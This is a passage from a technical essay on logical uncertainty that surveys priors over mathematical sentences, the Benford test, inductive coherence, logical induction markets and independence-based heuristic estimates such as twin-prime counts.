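| Only a is true | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Only b is true | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Only c is true | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Total probability of q | 3/8 | 1/2 |

Dividing each case by the total gives 1/3 for each statement in the first column, but 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in the second. The conditioning is correct in both columns, so the difference comes from the prior. If a and q are both true, b and c must be false, so two coin flips settle everything. If a is false and q is true, the process needs a third flip to choose between b and c. Flipping a coin for q directly raises its probability from 3/8 to 1/2, and the whole increase goes to the case where only a is true.

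For the long list, the reader's prior also falls below the floor. If only fair coin flips settle the 10¹⁰⁰ statements, the probability that exactly 90% are true is about 2^(−5.3 × 10⁹⁹). Stating this in a sentence might take 500 bits, in which case the floor requires a probability of at least 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. Demski's process meets the floor by drawing that sentence directly, usually long before it has settled most of the list, and this causes the distortion.

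The floor and the frequency requirement are compatible here. A prior could set aside a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ for the sentence and spread it evenly over all arrangements in which exactly 90% of the statements are true. Demski's process still settles statements one at a time with a fair coin, so it doesn't spread the probability evenly.

### When a simple number is a likelier exception

Manfred defended simplicity priors in the discussion of Hahn's note. An agent that looks for simple patterns will often treat simple numbers differently from complicated ones, and sometimes it should. In his most extreme case, φ is false for exactly one number, and the agent knows that this number has a description of less than 100 bits. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ numbers (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) have such a description. If the agent spreads its probability evenly over them, each has a chance of at least about 10⁻³⁰ of being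 the exception. Nearly all numbers below 10¹⁰⁰ have no description that short, so they have no chance of being the exception. In this case, the agent's information about the complexity of the pattern justifies treating simple numbers as likelier exceptions.

Manfred also noted that the effect should nearly vanish if φ is true of half the numbers. Every pattern then has an opposite, with true and false swapped, that is about as simple and also fits. A simple number is an exception in only one of the two.

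Demski defended his prior more directly by arguing that Hahn had considered only theories that settle the list by coin flips, and that these are not especially simple. The theory that φ holds for every number not divisible by 10 also makes exactly 90% of the list true, and it can be stated in one short sentence. There are nine similar theories, one for each of the other last digits. If the agent gives all ten the same weight, every φ(n) gets a probability of 0.9, whether or not n has a short description. If these theories had three quarters of the probability and the coin-flip theories had the rest, a short statement would get 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8.

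It isn't clear that such rules would get that much weight, because a rule has to agree with every statement the process settled before drawing it. If the process first settled 30 statements by coin flips, the chance that all of them fit the rule about divisibility by 10 is about one in a billion, but the claim that exactly 90% of the list is true is consistent with any 30 outcomes. Since many statements φ(n) are shorter than the rule, the process will often have settled a lot of them before drawing the rule.

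Observing individual truth values would help. Demski suggested theories in which φ depends on other unknown properties, each of which holds for a given number with probability 1/2. If φ holds whenever F or G does, its probability is 0.75. With five such properties, "F or G or H, or both I and J" gives 29/32, or about 0.91. On a sequence that is 90% true, each observed statement favors this last theory over fair coin flips by about 0.53 bits on average, so if the theory is 300 bits longer, it would catch up with the fair-coin theory after about 570 observations. Demski acknowledged that his prior might still give simpler statements probabilities closer to 0.5.

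The remaining case is the one Hahn had in mind, where the exceptions follow no pattern the agent can find. He asked Manfred whether an agent that had seen a million values of a random sequence that is 90% true would give φ(x) similar probabilities for simple and complicated x. Manfred concluded that they had been discussing different problems. His defense assumed the agent knows something about the complexity of φ, and he blamed Hahn's result on a poor method of updating on outside information.

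Hahn also worried about statements that belong to more than one sequence. If φ(c) is in one sequence where 90% of the statements are true and another where 30% are, the frequency requirement, as he states it, does not determine the probability of φ(c).

### Proposed repairs

Hahn describes three ideas from the workshop, none of them complete. Christiano proposed choosing the coherent prior that maximizes a quantity similar to entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty:

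the sum over all sentences φ of −µ(φ) × P(φ) × log P(φ)

(Hahn's formula omits the minus sign, and as written would reward certainty.) He proposed this for ease of computation, and it doesn't solve the frequency problem. Uncertainty about short sentences counts for more in the sum, so maximizing the sum keeps their probabilities close to 1/2. Suppose exactly one of a, b and c is true, and a is two bits shorter than the others. If the sum includes only these three statements and their negations, a gets probability 0.44 and b and c get 0.28 each. On the long list, if a typical statement gets 0.9, one that is ten bits shorter gets about 0.5005. Ordinary entropy, computed over whole arrangements of truth values without length weights, would give every statement on the list 0.9.

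Hahn considered it more promising to change what the agent conditions on. Instead of learning that 90% of the statements are true, the agent would learn that a statement drawn at random, with short statements more likely to be drawn, is true with probability 0.9. However, he noted that the language has no way to refer to the length weights. One would have to add new symbols for them and extend the definition of coherence.

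With decimal numerals at 4 bits a digit, this change protects the short statements. Numbers of up to three digits have about 76% of the total weight, so even if all the exceptions fell among them, the statements about them would still have an average probability of at least 0.87. But the information barely constrains the long statements. Numbers with 100 digits make up 90% of the list but have only about 2 × 10⁻²¹ of the weight, so the statements about them could all be false without noticeably changing the weighted average. In Peano notation, the condition can't hold, because φ(1) alone has 15/16 of the weight. The weighted share of true statements is therefore at least 15/16 if φ(1) is true and at most 1/16 if it is false.

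The third idea uses compression. A sequence that is 90% true contains less information than a sequence of fair coin flips, so one can replace the statements φ(n) with a shorter list that determines them all. For random sequences of this kind, the best codes need about 0.47 bits per statement. For example, the first statement on the list could be "φ(1) to φ(7) are all true". A fair coin suits this statement well, because 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. If it comes out false, further flips could choose the first exception, with each of the seven places equally likely. φ(1) would then be true with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 6/7, or about 0.93.

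Drawing sentences by length alone wouldn't produce this result, since φ(1) is shorter than the statement about all seven and would usually come up first. Hahn suggests choosing groups of sentences at once, or choosing sentences partly by how much mathematics they express, but he considers this approach less promising than changing the condition.

Readers of the note proposed two simpler repairs. One was to draw sentences from a finite set with equal probability, ignoring length. If the set contains the whole list, every statement gets 0.9 by symmetry, and a, b and c get 1/3 each. But a short theory no longer has an advantage over a long one, and the bound on errors in Demski's prior depended on that advantage. Equal weights are also impossible over an infinite set.

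Manfred suggested drawing a complete set of truth values at random and discarding it if it conflicts with what the agent has learned. Someone who had considered similar ideas at the workshop replied that the result depends too much on which sentences are in the set. If the set contains only a and its negation, a gets probability 1/2. Adding a statement d that implies a leaves three consistent ways to assign truth values, and a is true in two of them, so its probability rises to 2/3. With ten unrelated statements that each imply a, it rises to 1024/1025. The probability changes even though the agent has learned nothing about a, and it need not converge as more sentences are added, so this method fails the stability requirement.

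### Christiano's 2014 report

In 2014 Christiano published a longer proposal, *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics*. According to its abstract, which MIRI reprinted, the main technical difficulty is to relax logical consistency enough for a bounded reasoner while keeping useful inference and correct updating. *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities* gives a simplified version in four steps:

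1. Choose a finite pool of sentences and include their negations.
2. Impose constraints that a program can check quickly by comparing pairs of sentences. For example, A and "not not A" must have the same probability.
3. Give each sentence a starting weight that is larger for shorter sentences.
4. Among all the assignments that meet the constraints, choose the one closest to the starting weights, using cross-entropy to measure closeness.

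Because the constraints are limited, the agent can be uncertain about facts that its axioms already settle. Its pool might contain the four possible last digits of the googolth prime and enough sentences to establish that exactly one is correct. Identifying it would take far more computation than a quick check allows, so the constraints don't rule out the other three, and all four can keep probabilities between 0 and 1. Christiano's scheme is intended to produce such intermediate probabilities, whereas Demski's sampling program has them only while its estimates are unfinished.

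The report also treats a mathematical theory as a hidden structure that constrains what an agent can observe, so physical evidence can change the agent's beliefs about mathematical facts. Suppose an agent gives each possible last digit of the trillionth prime (1, 3, 7 or 9) a probability of 1/4. It then reads "7" on the screen of a computer that is right 99% of the time and otherwise shows one of the other three digits at random. The agent's probability for 7 rises to 0.2475/(0.2475 + 0.0025), or 0.99.

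Manfred compared this scheme with his own earlier one, which proves what it can and then chooses the assignment with the most entropy. He found that both prove much the same kinds of theorems and the biggest difference is Christiano's starting weights.

The effect of these weights on the 90% problem depends on how one measures closeness. Suppose each φ(n) is in the pool with a negation of the same length, and the probabilities of the φ(n) must average 0.9. One measure adds up P × log(P/µ) over all the sentences. The length weights then cancel within each pair, so length has no influence and every φ(n) gets 0.9. Another measure adds up µ × log(µ/P). Short statements then stay close to 1/2, much as they do under weighted entropy. If a typical φ(n) gets 0.9, one that is ten bits shorter gets about 0.501.

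The limited constraints make it hard for the agent to use the frequency. "Exactly 90% of the list is true" is compatible with both φ(c) and "not φ(c)", so the agent learns nothing about φ(c) by comparing these pairs. The pool needs other sentences to connect the frequency to φ(c), which could be running totals such as "exactly k of the first m statements are true". A list of a thousand statements needs about half a million of these totals, and a list of 10¹⁰⁰ needs about 5 × 10¹⁹⁹. A bounded agent would need a way to get from the frequency to the single case without going through the whole list.

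The choice of pool and the shape of the starting weights also remain open questions. In January 2015, some months after Christiano's report, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote in a MIRI overview of the field that there was not yet a satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty.

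## Putting the simplicity weights on predictors instead of statements

One statement's truth value isn't enough to judge whether 0.3 was a good probability for it, but the truth values of a long sequence of similar statements are. Suppose 30.1% of the statements in a sequence are true and no quick calculation reveals which. Under the logarithmic penalty used earlier for A, B and C, an agent that assigns each statement probability 0.301 has an average penalty of 0.88. The average is 1 for an agent that always answers 1/2 and 1.11 for one that always answers 0.1.

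In 2015 researchers at MIRI began attaching length weights to programs that make or test predictions about statements, instead of to the statements themselves. A short program can give a short statement a low probability, so it no longer matters whether a statement or its negation takes fewer symbols to write. Each program also builds up a record of successes and failures, which can eventually outweigh its initial length weight.

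### Statements that look like coin flips

Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) proposed a minimum requirement for any method that assigns probabilities quickly in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*. It uses the numbers 3↑ⁿ3, where n is the number of arrows and each extra arrow repeats the operation before it. One arrow is exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. Two arrows make a tower of exponents, so 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows make a tower of that many 3s, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit.

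All these numbers are powers of 3. The first digits of ordinary powers of 3 provably follow Benford's law, which gives the digit d a frequency of log₁₀(1 + 1/d). For the digit 1, this is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. Six of the first 20 powers of 3 begin with a 1. A method passes the Benford test if the probability it assigns to "3↑ⁿ3 begins with a 1" approaches log₁₀ 2 as n grows, while it runs within a time limit far too short to compute the digit.

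Nobody has proved that the towers behave like ordinary powers of 3, so the target of 0.301 is a conjecture. A program could also pass with 0.301 built in. The generalized Benford test therefore requires the right limit on every sequence whose truth values look like flips of a biased coin.

To make "look like" precise, Garrabrant and colleagues define an irreducible pattern. It is an infinite set of statements, each of them provable or refutable, whose members a program can recognize within the time limit. The pattern has probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every program W and every m of at least 3 for which W picks out that many statements from the set,

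|r − p| < c × k × √(log log m) / √m

Here k is the length of W in bits, and r is the share of true statements among the first m that W picks out. If p is 0.301 and c is 1, and a 20-bit program picks out a million statements, between 26.9% and 33.3% of them must be true. The allowed gap between r and p is ten times as large for a 200-bit program, because a long program can contain a list of statements that happen to be true. Genuine flips of a biased coin satisfy the condition with probability 1, for some c, but they would violate a bound that shrank any faster as m grew.

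The algorithm that passes the test works on one statement at a time. For statement number N, it tries the candidate probabilities 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1, and tests each candidate P with pairs of programs, X and Y. Each program picks out a set of statements that includes number N. The algorithm goes through the statements that lie in both sets, in order, until it reaches one it can't settle in the time allowed. If it has settled Q statements and a fraction F of them are true, the score of P is the larger of these two numbers:

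- the length of X
- |F − P| × √Q / (length of Y × √(log log Q))

For each Y, the algorithm keeps the lowest score that any X can achieve. It then takes the highest of these over all Y, and returns the candidate whose highest score is smallest. A candidate therefore does badly if a short Y picks out many statements with a clearly different frequency, and no short X can narrow them down to a set that fits the candidate.

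Garrabrant and colleagues prove that on every irreducible pattern the algorithm's answers converge to the pattern's probability p. Let Z be a program that recognizes the pattern. If P is close to p, setting X = Z keeps the score below a fixed number, whatever Y is. Otherwise, setting Y = Z makes the score grow without limit, because every short X leaves a set in which the frequency is still about p.

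Convergence can be very slow. Suppose Y is a 20-bit program for a pattern with probability 0.301, and X is a 10-bit program that accepts every statement. After one million settled statements, the candidates 0, 0.301 and 1/2 all score 10. The pseudocode keeps the lowest of the tied candidates, so with only these two programs it would return 0. After 100 million settled statements, 0.301 still scores 10, but 1/2 scores 58.

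For the towers, only two cases have known answers, 27 and 7,625,597,484,987, and neither begins with a 1. The algorithm is also slow, taking up to about T(N) × N⁴ × log T(N) steps with a time limit T(N). If T(N) is just N and a 52-bit sentence is number 2⁵² on the list, that is about 10⁸⁰ steps.

### Respecting relations between statements

The Benford algorithm handles each statement separately, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that its probabilities for A and "not A" add up to 1 when their truth values don't form an irreducible pattern. The theorem covers sentences that the axioms prove or disprove. If A is provable, then A, "not not A", "not not not not A" and so on form an irreducible pattern with probability 1, so the algorithm's probabilities for them approach 1. If the axioms leave A open, it isn't clear that the probabilities along this chain converge. Garrabrant and colleagues asked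 whether any program could pass the generalized test and also converge on a coherent prior.

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, began with the relations between statements instead. They wanted a program to notice such relations before it can prove them, which convergence on a coherent prior doesn't require. They call a sequence of sentences quickly computable if a program can print the n-th sentence in a time polynomial in n, however long its proof may be. A series of estimates is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

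- The probability of a contradiction approaches 0.
- If every sentence in a quickly computable sequence implies the next, the probability of the n-th sentence at step n approaches a limit.
- If three quickly computable sequences always have exactly one true sentence among their n-th members, the probabilities of those three sentences at step n approach a total of 1.

Most of the consequences follow from the third condition. If one of its three sequences consists of theorems and the other two of contradictions, the probabilities of the contradictions approach 0, so those of the theorems must approach 1, even if their proofs grow faster than exponentially. The condition also extends to more than three sequences. For example, the four statements that the 10ⁿ-th prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 must have probabilities at step n that add up to nearly 1 once n is large, long before anyone can compute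 the prime. Since a program can print the same sentence forever, the conditions also apply to each single sentence, which makes the final probabilities coherent.

To meet these conditions, Garrabrant and colleagues modify Demski's random draw. They draw programs instead of sentences, again favoring short ones, and either keep everything a program prints or discard all of it. A 40-bit program that prints a sequence of theorems can therefore add them all at once, even if some take thousands of bits to write.

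At step n, the procedure makes 2ⁿ draws and searches proofs of length up to 2ⁿ for contradictions. By step 43, the chance that it has drawn that 40-bit program at least once is above 99.9%, though it may need longer to eliminate programs that make false claims. Its consistency check also avoids the dead end in the workshop's coin-flipping process, where short proofs ruled out both A and "not A" but not the theory itself. The check rejects any theory that has a part to which neither A nor "not A" can be added. The procedure again requires an enormous amount of computation. Each draw at step n uses 2ⁿ random bits, so the eight draws at step 3 already use 64 bits in total, which gives 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, possible results.

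Inductive coherence puts no condition on frequencies. For the last digit of the 10ⁿ-th prime, probabilities of 0.996, 0.004, 0 and 0 add up to 1, and so do four probabilities of 1/4. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that an inductively coherent program might not learn to give a remote digit of π a one-in-ten chance of being 7. They did not yet know how to reconcile their approach with the one behind the Benford test. Part of the difficulty is that a program in the random draw can only assert sentences outright, so it can't give a probability such as one in ten. The Benford algorithm also lacks something the other approach has, because it compares frequencies and never checks how one sentence bears on another.

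### Prices instead of theories

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) combined the two properties by treating probabilities as prices. Every sentence has a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's probability for a sentence on a given day is the price at which the agent will buy or sell that share. A proof search produces a growing list of theorems, which on day n might, for example, contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

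The traders in this market are programs. On day n, each trader must output its strategy in time polynomial in n. A strategy is a formula for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at any given prices. The formula must be continuous, so that a small change in prices causes only a small change in the number of shares traded.

Some shares never pay out, because the axioms don't settle the sentence. The value of a trader's holdings therefore depends on which possible worlds remain. A world is any way of marking sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but settle neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents, for $5. Once "A or B" is published, these shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world, so the trader has gained at least $5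 even though the shares never pay out.

A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all worlds not yet ruled out on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion requires that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market, and prices that meet it form a logical inductor. The criterion is a weaker version of the betting argument for coherence. A bookie who misprices the sixth digit of π can lose 90 cents on a ticket and still meet the criterion, as long as no polynomial-time trader can keep taking money from the bookie forever.

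Garrabrant and colleagues show how a program can find such prices. In the simplest case, with one trader, any list of prices can be adjusted by adding to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices (or subtracting the number it would sell), then capping the results at 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some list of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At these prices, the trader buys shares only at $1 and sells them only at $0, so it can't gain in any world. For example, a trader that orders 10 × (0.6 − q) shares at a price of q leads to a price of 0.6.

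Brouwer's theorem guarantees a stable price only if the trader's orders change continuously with the price. For a sentence that is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents, a trader who bought whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold whenever it wasn't would leave no stable price. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must order nothing at some price in between. The market can set the price to a fraction close to the exact fixed point, chosen so that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, and so at most a dollar in total.

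To deal with all polynomial-time traders at once, the program lists them and merges them into a single large trader. It includes each trader once for every whole-dollar budget b, scaling down the trader's orders so that it can't lose more than b dollars in any remaining world. The kth trader on the list, with budget b, joins on day k with a weight of 2^(−k−b).

The weights limit how much any trader can win. If every trader lost its whole budget, the large trader would lose $2, the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b. The large trader can't gain more than $1. So the trader in place k with budget b can't gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars, because otherwise the large trader would gain more than $1 even if all the others lost their budgets. With a budget of $1, the limit is $6,144 for the tenth trader and about $6.4 billion for the thirtieth.

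These weights depend on a trader's position in the list, not on the length of its program. If the list runs from short to long, a 20-bit program might be about the millionth entry and get a weight of around 2^(−1,000,000). The same argument works for any positive weights with a finite total, so one could instead weight by length and give that program 2⁻²⁰. The prices meet the criterion under either choice, but the choice greatly affects how soon they become useful.

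### Two traders betting on primes

A simpler market with only two traders shows how the weights wear off. Let each trader bet in proportion to its wealth. A trader with wealth w and probability p orders w(p − q)/(q(1 − q)) shares at a price of q. The two orders cancel when the price is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. (Garrabrant and colleagues describe their own method as an extension of work by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, who used a similar market to build a learning algorithm.)

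Suppose the traders bet on whether the 10ⁿ-th prime ends in 7, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The googolth prime is number 100 in this sequence. Trader A is a 10-bit program that gives every statement 1/2. Trader B is a 20-bit program that gives every statement 1/4. With length weights as their starting wealth, A has 1,024 times as much as B. Each time a prime turns out not to end in 7, B's wealth grows by a factor of 0.75/0.5, or 1.5, relative to A's. Each time one does end in 7, it halves. If a quarter of the settled primes end in 7, the price of the next statement develops as follows:

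| Statements settled | A starts with 1,024 times B's wealth | Equal wealth | B starts with 1,024 times A's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4998 | 0.375 | 0.2502 |
| 20 | 0.497 | 0.267 | 0.250 |
| 40 | 0.461 | 0.251 | 0.250 |
| 60 | 0.321 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 100 | 0.251 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

B gains about 0.19 bits on A per statement, so it makes up its 10-bit disadvantage after about 53 statements. However long the sequence continues, the market's total penalty exceeds B's by at most about 10 bits. Solomonoff's prior gives the same guarantee for a program that predicts observations, but putting the weights on single sentences gives no comparable guarantee.

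The guarantee covers only the total, not each bet. If the agent has settled only the first 20 statements, its price for the googolth prime is 0.497, 0.267 or 0.250, depending on the starting weights. The agent could do better by letting the same traders bet on ordinary primes first, since a computer can list millions of these and B would soon own nearly all the wealth.

Suppose a third trader, C, agrees with B about every prime of up to 100 digits but gives 0.9 to the digit 7 for every longer one. B and C have identical records on the primes that anyone has checked in this way, and checking more small primes won't separate them, so only their starting weights can. If the exception takes 15 extra bits to write, C starts with 1/32,768 of B's wealth, and once A's wealth is negligible, the price for the googolth prime is 0.25002.

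Unlike length weights on sentences, length weights on predictors usefully favor continuing a rule over making an exception to it where the agent has no data. This preference can also be the basis for the earlier assumption that remote digits of π resemble the digits people have examined. That resemblance is still an assumption, since nothing about programs guarantees that large primes follow the shorter rule. The list in the actual construction also doesn't have to run from short to long. If C came 15 places before B, with the weights halving at each place, the price would be close to 0.9.

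### What the prices learn

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of any logical inductor converge, and that the limiting prices are coherent. The more useful theorems concern the price of the n-th statement in a sequence on day n, possibly long before a proof is found. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems, these prices approach 1. For example, suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, and the axioms can prove this for each particular input, by tracing the run, but not for all inputs at once. A trader that buys "input n gives 0, 1 or 2" whenever its price is low would make money repeatedly, so the price can't stay low. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

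Logical inductors also satisfy all the conditions of inductive coherence, so the four prices for the last digit of the 10ⁿ-th prime approach a total of 1 along the sequence. Another theorem shows that if a sequence of statements is pseudorandom with frequency p, the price of the n-th statement on day n approaches p. Pseudorandom here means that a fraction p of the statements are true in the long run, both in the whole sequence and in every infinite selection that an efficient, continuous rule can make from it using the day and the prices so far. If the last digits of these primes are pseudorandom in this sense, with frequency 1/4 each, all four prices approach 1/4. The theorem also gives about 0.9 for a sequence that is 90% true, even on a quickly computable list of numbers with short names, if the truth values on that list look equally random.

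A stronger version handles sequences whose overall frequency never settles. For example, statements could come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with each group assigned its own very remote digit of π, and all the statements in a group true if its digit is even and false if it is odd. After a group of a billion true statements, the overall share of true statements is close to 1, and a later group of false ones can bring it close to 0. An agent that gives each statement probability 1/2 will look badly calibrated most of the time, but it has no better option if it can't predict the digits. The stronger theorem applies only to selections that place a limited total weight on the statements between one point and a suitably later one, by which time the agent can have had feedback, and it gives the correct probability of 1/2.

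For sentences that the axioms leave open, simplicity still matters in the limit. Let κ(φ) be the prefix complexity of φ, the length of the shortest input that makes a fixed universal machine print φ. It is a close relative of Kolmogorov complexity and also ignores running time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove what they call Occam bounds. For each logical inductor there is a constant C above 0 such that the limiting price P(φ) satisfies:

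- P(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ)) if the axioms don't refute φ
- P(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)) if the axioms don't prove φ

A hypothetical trader illustrates why such a floor exists. For every ℓ-bit program that prints a sentence, it sets aside 2^(−ℓ) dollars to buy shares in that sentence. By the Kraft inequality, these amounts never total more than a dollar. A sentence with a 20-bit program gets 2⁻²⁰ dollars, less than a thousandth of a cent. If the sentence's price drops to 2⁻³⁰, that money buys 1,024 shares, worth $1,024 in any remaining world where the sentence is true. If the ratio of a sentence's price to 2^(−κ) could get arbitrarily close to zero, the trader's possible gains would have no limit while its losses stayed below a dollar.

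The bound resembles the floor in Demski's prior, but it depends on the length of the sentence's shortest program instead of its written length. An open sentence containing a numeral of a thousand nines might be over 4,000 bits long and still have a program of 60 bits. Demski's guaranteed minimum is then below 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰, while the Occam bound is C × 2⁻⁶⁰. The Occam bound also follows from the logical induction criterion alone, so it holds for every logical inductor, whatever weights were used to construct it. Its weakness is that C is unknown. If C is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the bound for that sentence is only 2⁻¹⁰⁶⁰, and for any finite collection of open sentences, C could be too small for the bound to be useful to the agent.

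Since logical inductors are computable and keep this floor, the theorem by Sawin and Demski implies that their probabilities can't approach 1 for every true Π1 sentence. The probability of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" stays below 1 forever. Their probabilities are still almost as good for practical purposes. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability on day n of "no proof of a contradiction from Peano arithmetic has f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n grows, assuming that there is no contradiction. The remaining doubt about consistency concerns only a possible contradiction at a non-standard number.

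### Comparison with Solomonoff's prior

A logical inductor can also predict observations. To set this up, we add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language, one for each observed bit, with axioms that imply nothing about them. The limiting prices then give every finite string of bits a probability of at least a constant times its probability under the universal semimeasure, the technical name for a prior of Solomonoff's kind. If the constant is 2⁻⁵⁰, the total logarithmic penalty exceeds that of Solomonoff's prior by at most 50 on any sequence of observations.

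For any fixed factor, a logical inductor's limiting price for some string exceeds the universal semimeasure's probability by more than that factor. Garrabrant and colleagues trace this to complete theories that contain Peano arithmetic, which settle every sentence of the language. A logical inductor gives the set of all these theories a positive probability, but a universal semimeasure gives it none. A program can approximate the semimeasure from below, so if the set had a positive probability, a program with random draws would have a positive chance of printing a complete extension of Peano arithmetic, which is impossible.

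Another obstacle to cousin_it's idea of predicting truth values with Solomonoff's prior is that, as the agent conditions on more and more axioms, the total probability of everything consistent with them shrinks towards zero. Each conditional probability is then a ratio of two numbers approaching zero, and is not guaranteed to behave sensibly. Logical inductors behave better, but their limiting probabilities are only limit-computable, so Mercier and colleagues' objection to limit-computable priors applies to them too.

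### Prices on a particular day

None of these theorems constrains the price of a particular sentence on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. Their example sets every price to 0 on day 23, but one could do the same for the first googol days. The statement about the googolth prime is number 100 in its sequence, and the theorem that the price approaches 1/4 doesn't establish whether it is close to 1/4 by day 100.

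The paper's construction is more sensible than this, but its early prices are still largely arbitrary. On day 1, only the first trader on the list takes part, so that program alone determines the prices. Each day, only finitely many sentences have nonzero prices, and all of them appear in some active trader's strategy. If no trader has yet traded a sentence about the googolth prime or its negation, both have a price of 0. The agent also cannot direct the traders to the question it wants to bet on. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm does not decide what to think about.

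They also call it "ultimately impractical", and the search for prices shows why. Each day the program tries lists of fractional prices until it finds one that keeps the large trader's gain small enough in every world. With 50 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10¹⁰⁰ lists, and for each one the program may have to check 2⁵⁰ ways of marking the sentences true or false. Whole cents also soon become too coarse, because the permitted gain halves every day.

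A faster search could not remove the problem entirely, because no logical inductor over axioms that can describe programs can run in polynomial time. Suppose one did, and consider again the sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader could compute today's price in advance and so learn whether the sentence is true. If the price is below 50 cents, the trader buys a share that will pay a dollar. Otherwise, it sells a share that will pay nothing for at least 50 cents. Its order is a fixed number of shares, so it satisfies the continuity requirement. The trader gains at least 50 cents each time, and it never risks more than a dollar because it waits for the proof search to settle each such sentence before betting on the next, so it would exploit the market.

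The inductor needs more computing time than the traders whose patterns it is supposed to learn. Admitting only traders that run within, say, n² steps reduces that computing time. Garrabrant and colleagues note that this makes the inductor faster and "dumber", because it then has to learn only the patterns that such traders can exploit.

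## Assuming independence until an explanation is found

Mathematicians can often estimate an uncomputed quantity with a few lines of arithmetic, without a prior over all sentences or a market of traders. They treat facts as unrelated unless they know of a connection, and revise the estimate when they notice one. Christiano, Neyman and Xu named this default in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). If an agent has probabilities for A and B and knows of no relation between them, its estimate for "A and B" is P(A) × P(B), regardless of how long A and B are.

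### Counting twin primes

Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, such as 11 and 13, but we can estimate how many pairs lie below a given number N by assuming that whether x is prime is independent of whether x + 2 is. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so x and x + 2 are both prime with probability about 1/(ln N)². For N = 10⁹, ln N is about 20.7, which gives about 2.33 million pairs.

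However, x and x + 2 are related through divisibility by small primes. x + 2 is odd whenever x is, so both are odd with probability 1/2, rather than the 1/4 that independence would give, and the estimate has to double. Neither number is a multiple of 3 only when x leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3. This has probability 1/3, rather than (2/3)², or 4/9, so the estimate is multiplied by 3/4. For any prime p above 2, the factor is p(p − 2)/(p − 1)², which is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7. The running product over the first four primes is 2, 1.5, 1.406, 1.367, and it converges to about 1.320 as more primes are included.

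Summing 1/(ln x)² over every x below N, instead of using the value at N throughout, also improves the estimate, because primes are more common among smaller numbers.

| Method | Twin prime pairs below 10⁹ |
|---|---|
| Independence, density at N | 2.33 million |
| The same, times 1.32 | 3.07 million |
| Independence, density at each x | 2.59 million |
| The same, times 1.32 | 3,425,308 |
| Actual count | 3,424,506 |

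The best estimate is off by 802, or about 0.02%. If pairs occurred independently at random, the count would have a standard deviation of about 1,850, so chance alone could easily produce an error this large. Still, nobody has proved that 1.32 is the only correction needed for large N.

An agent can use the same method to estimate the probability that the number two above the googolth prime is also prime. The natural logarithm of the googolth prime is about 236, so assuming independence gives a probability of 1 in 236, and the correction raises this to 1 in 179. If the agent then learns that the googolth prime ends in 3, the probability falls to 0, because the other number ends in 5. If it learns that the last digit is 1, 7 or 9, the probability rises to 1 in 134.

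### Cubes that never add up to a cube

Assuming independence also leads to a prediction of 2.33 million pairs of consecutive numbers below 10⁹ that are both prime. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Most people notice this at once, but some structure is much harder to find.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu give the example of a³ + b³ = c³, with a, b and c positive whole numbers. Suppose b is no larger than a. The sum lies between a³ and 2a³. This range contains a³ numbers, of which a have the form a³ + b³ and about 0.26a are cubes. If these two sets were unrelated, they would have about a × 0.26a/a³, or 0.26/a, numbers in common. As a increases, the total expected number of solutions grows without limit, though very slowly, reaching about one for a up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. On this estimate, a solution exists with probability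 1.

A search up to a million finds no solution, which would happen by chance only about 5% of the time. The search fails because the possible solutions are not independent. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability that a solution exists drops from 1 to 0.

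The probability of 1 accounted for chance but not for structure that nobody had noticed yet. The same is true of the twin prime conjecture. Assuming independence gives it probability 1 as well, because the expected number of pairs grows without limit. An agent that has to bet on the conjecture would need to lower that probability to allow for overlooked structure, and the method doesn't tell it by how much.

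Independence seems rarely to fail as completely as it does for cubes. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions. Independence predicts infinitely many, spaced far apart, and in 1988 Noam Elkies found solutions. The smallest has d = 422,481.

### What a heuristic estimator takes in and returns

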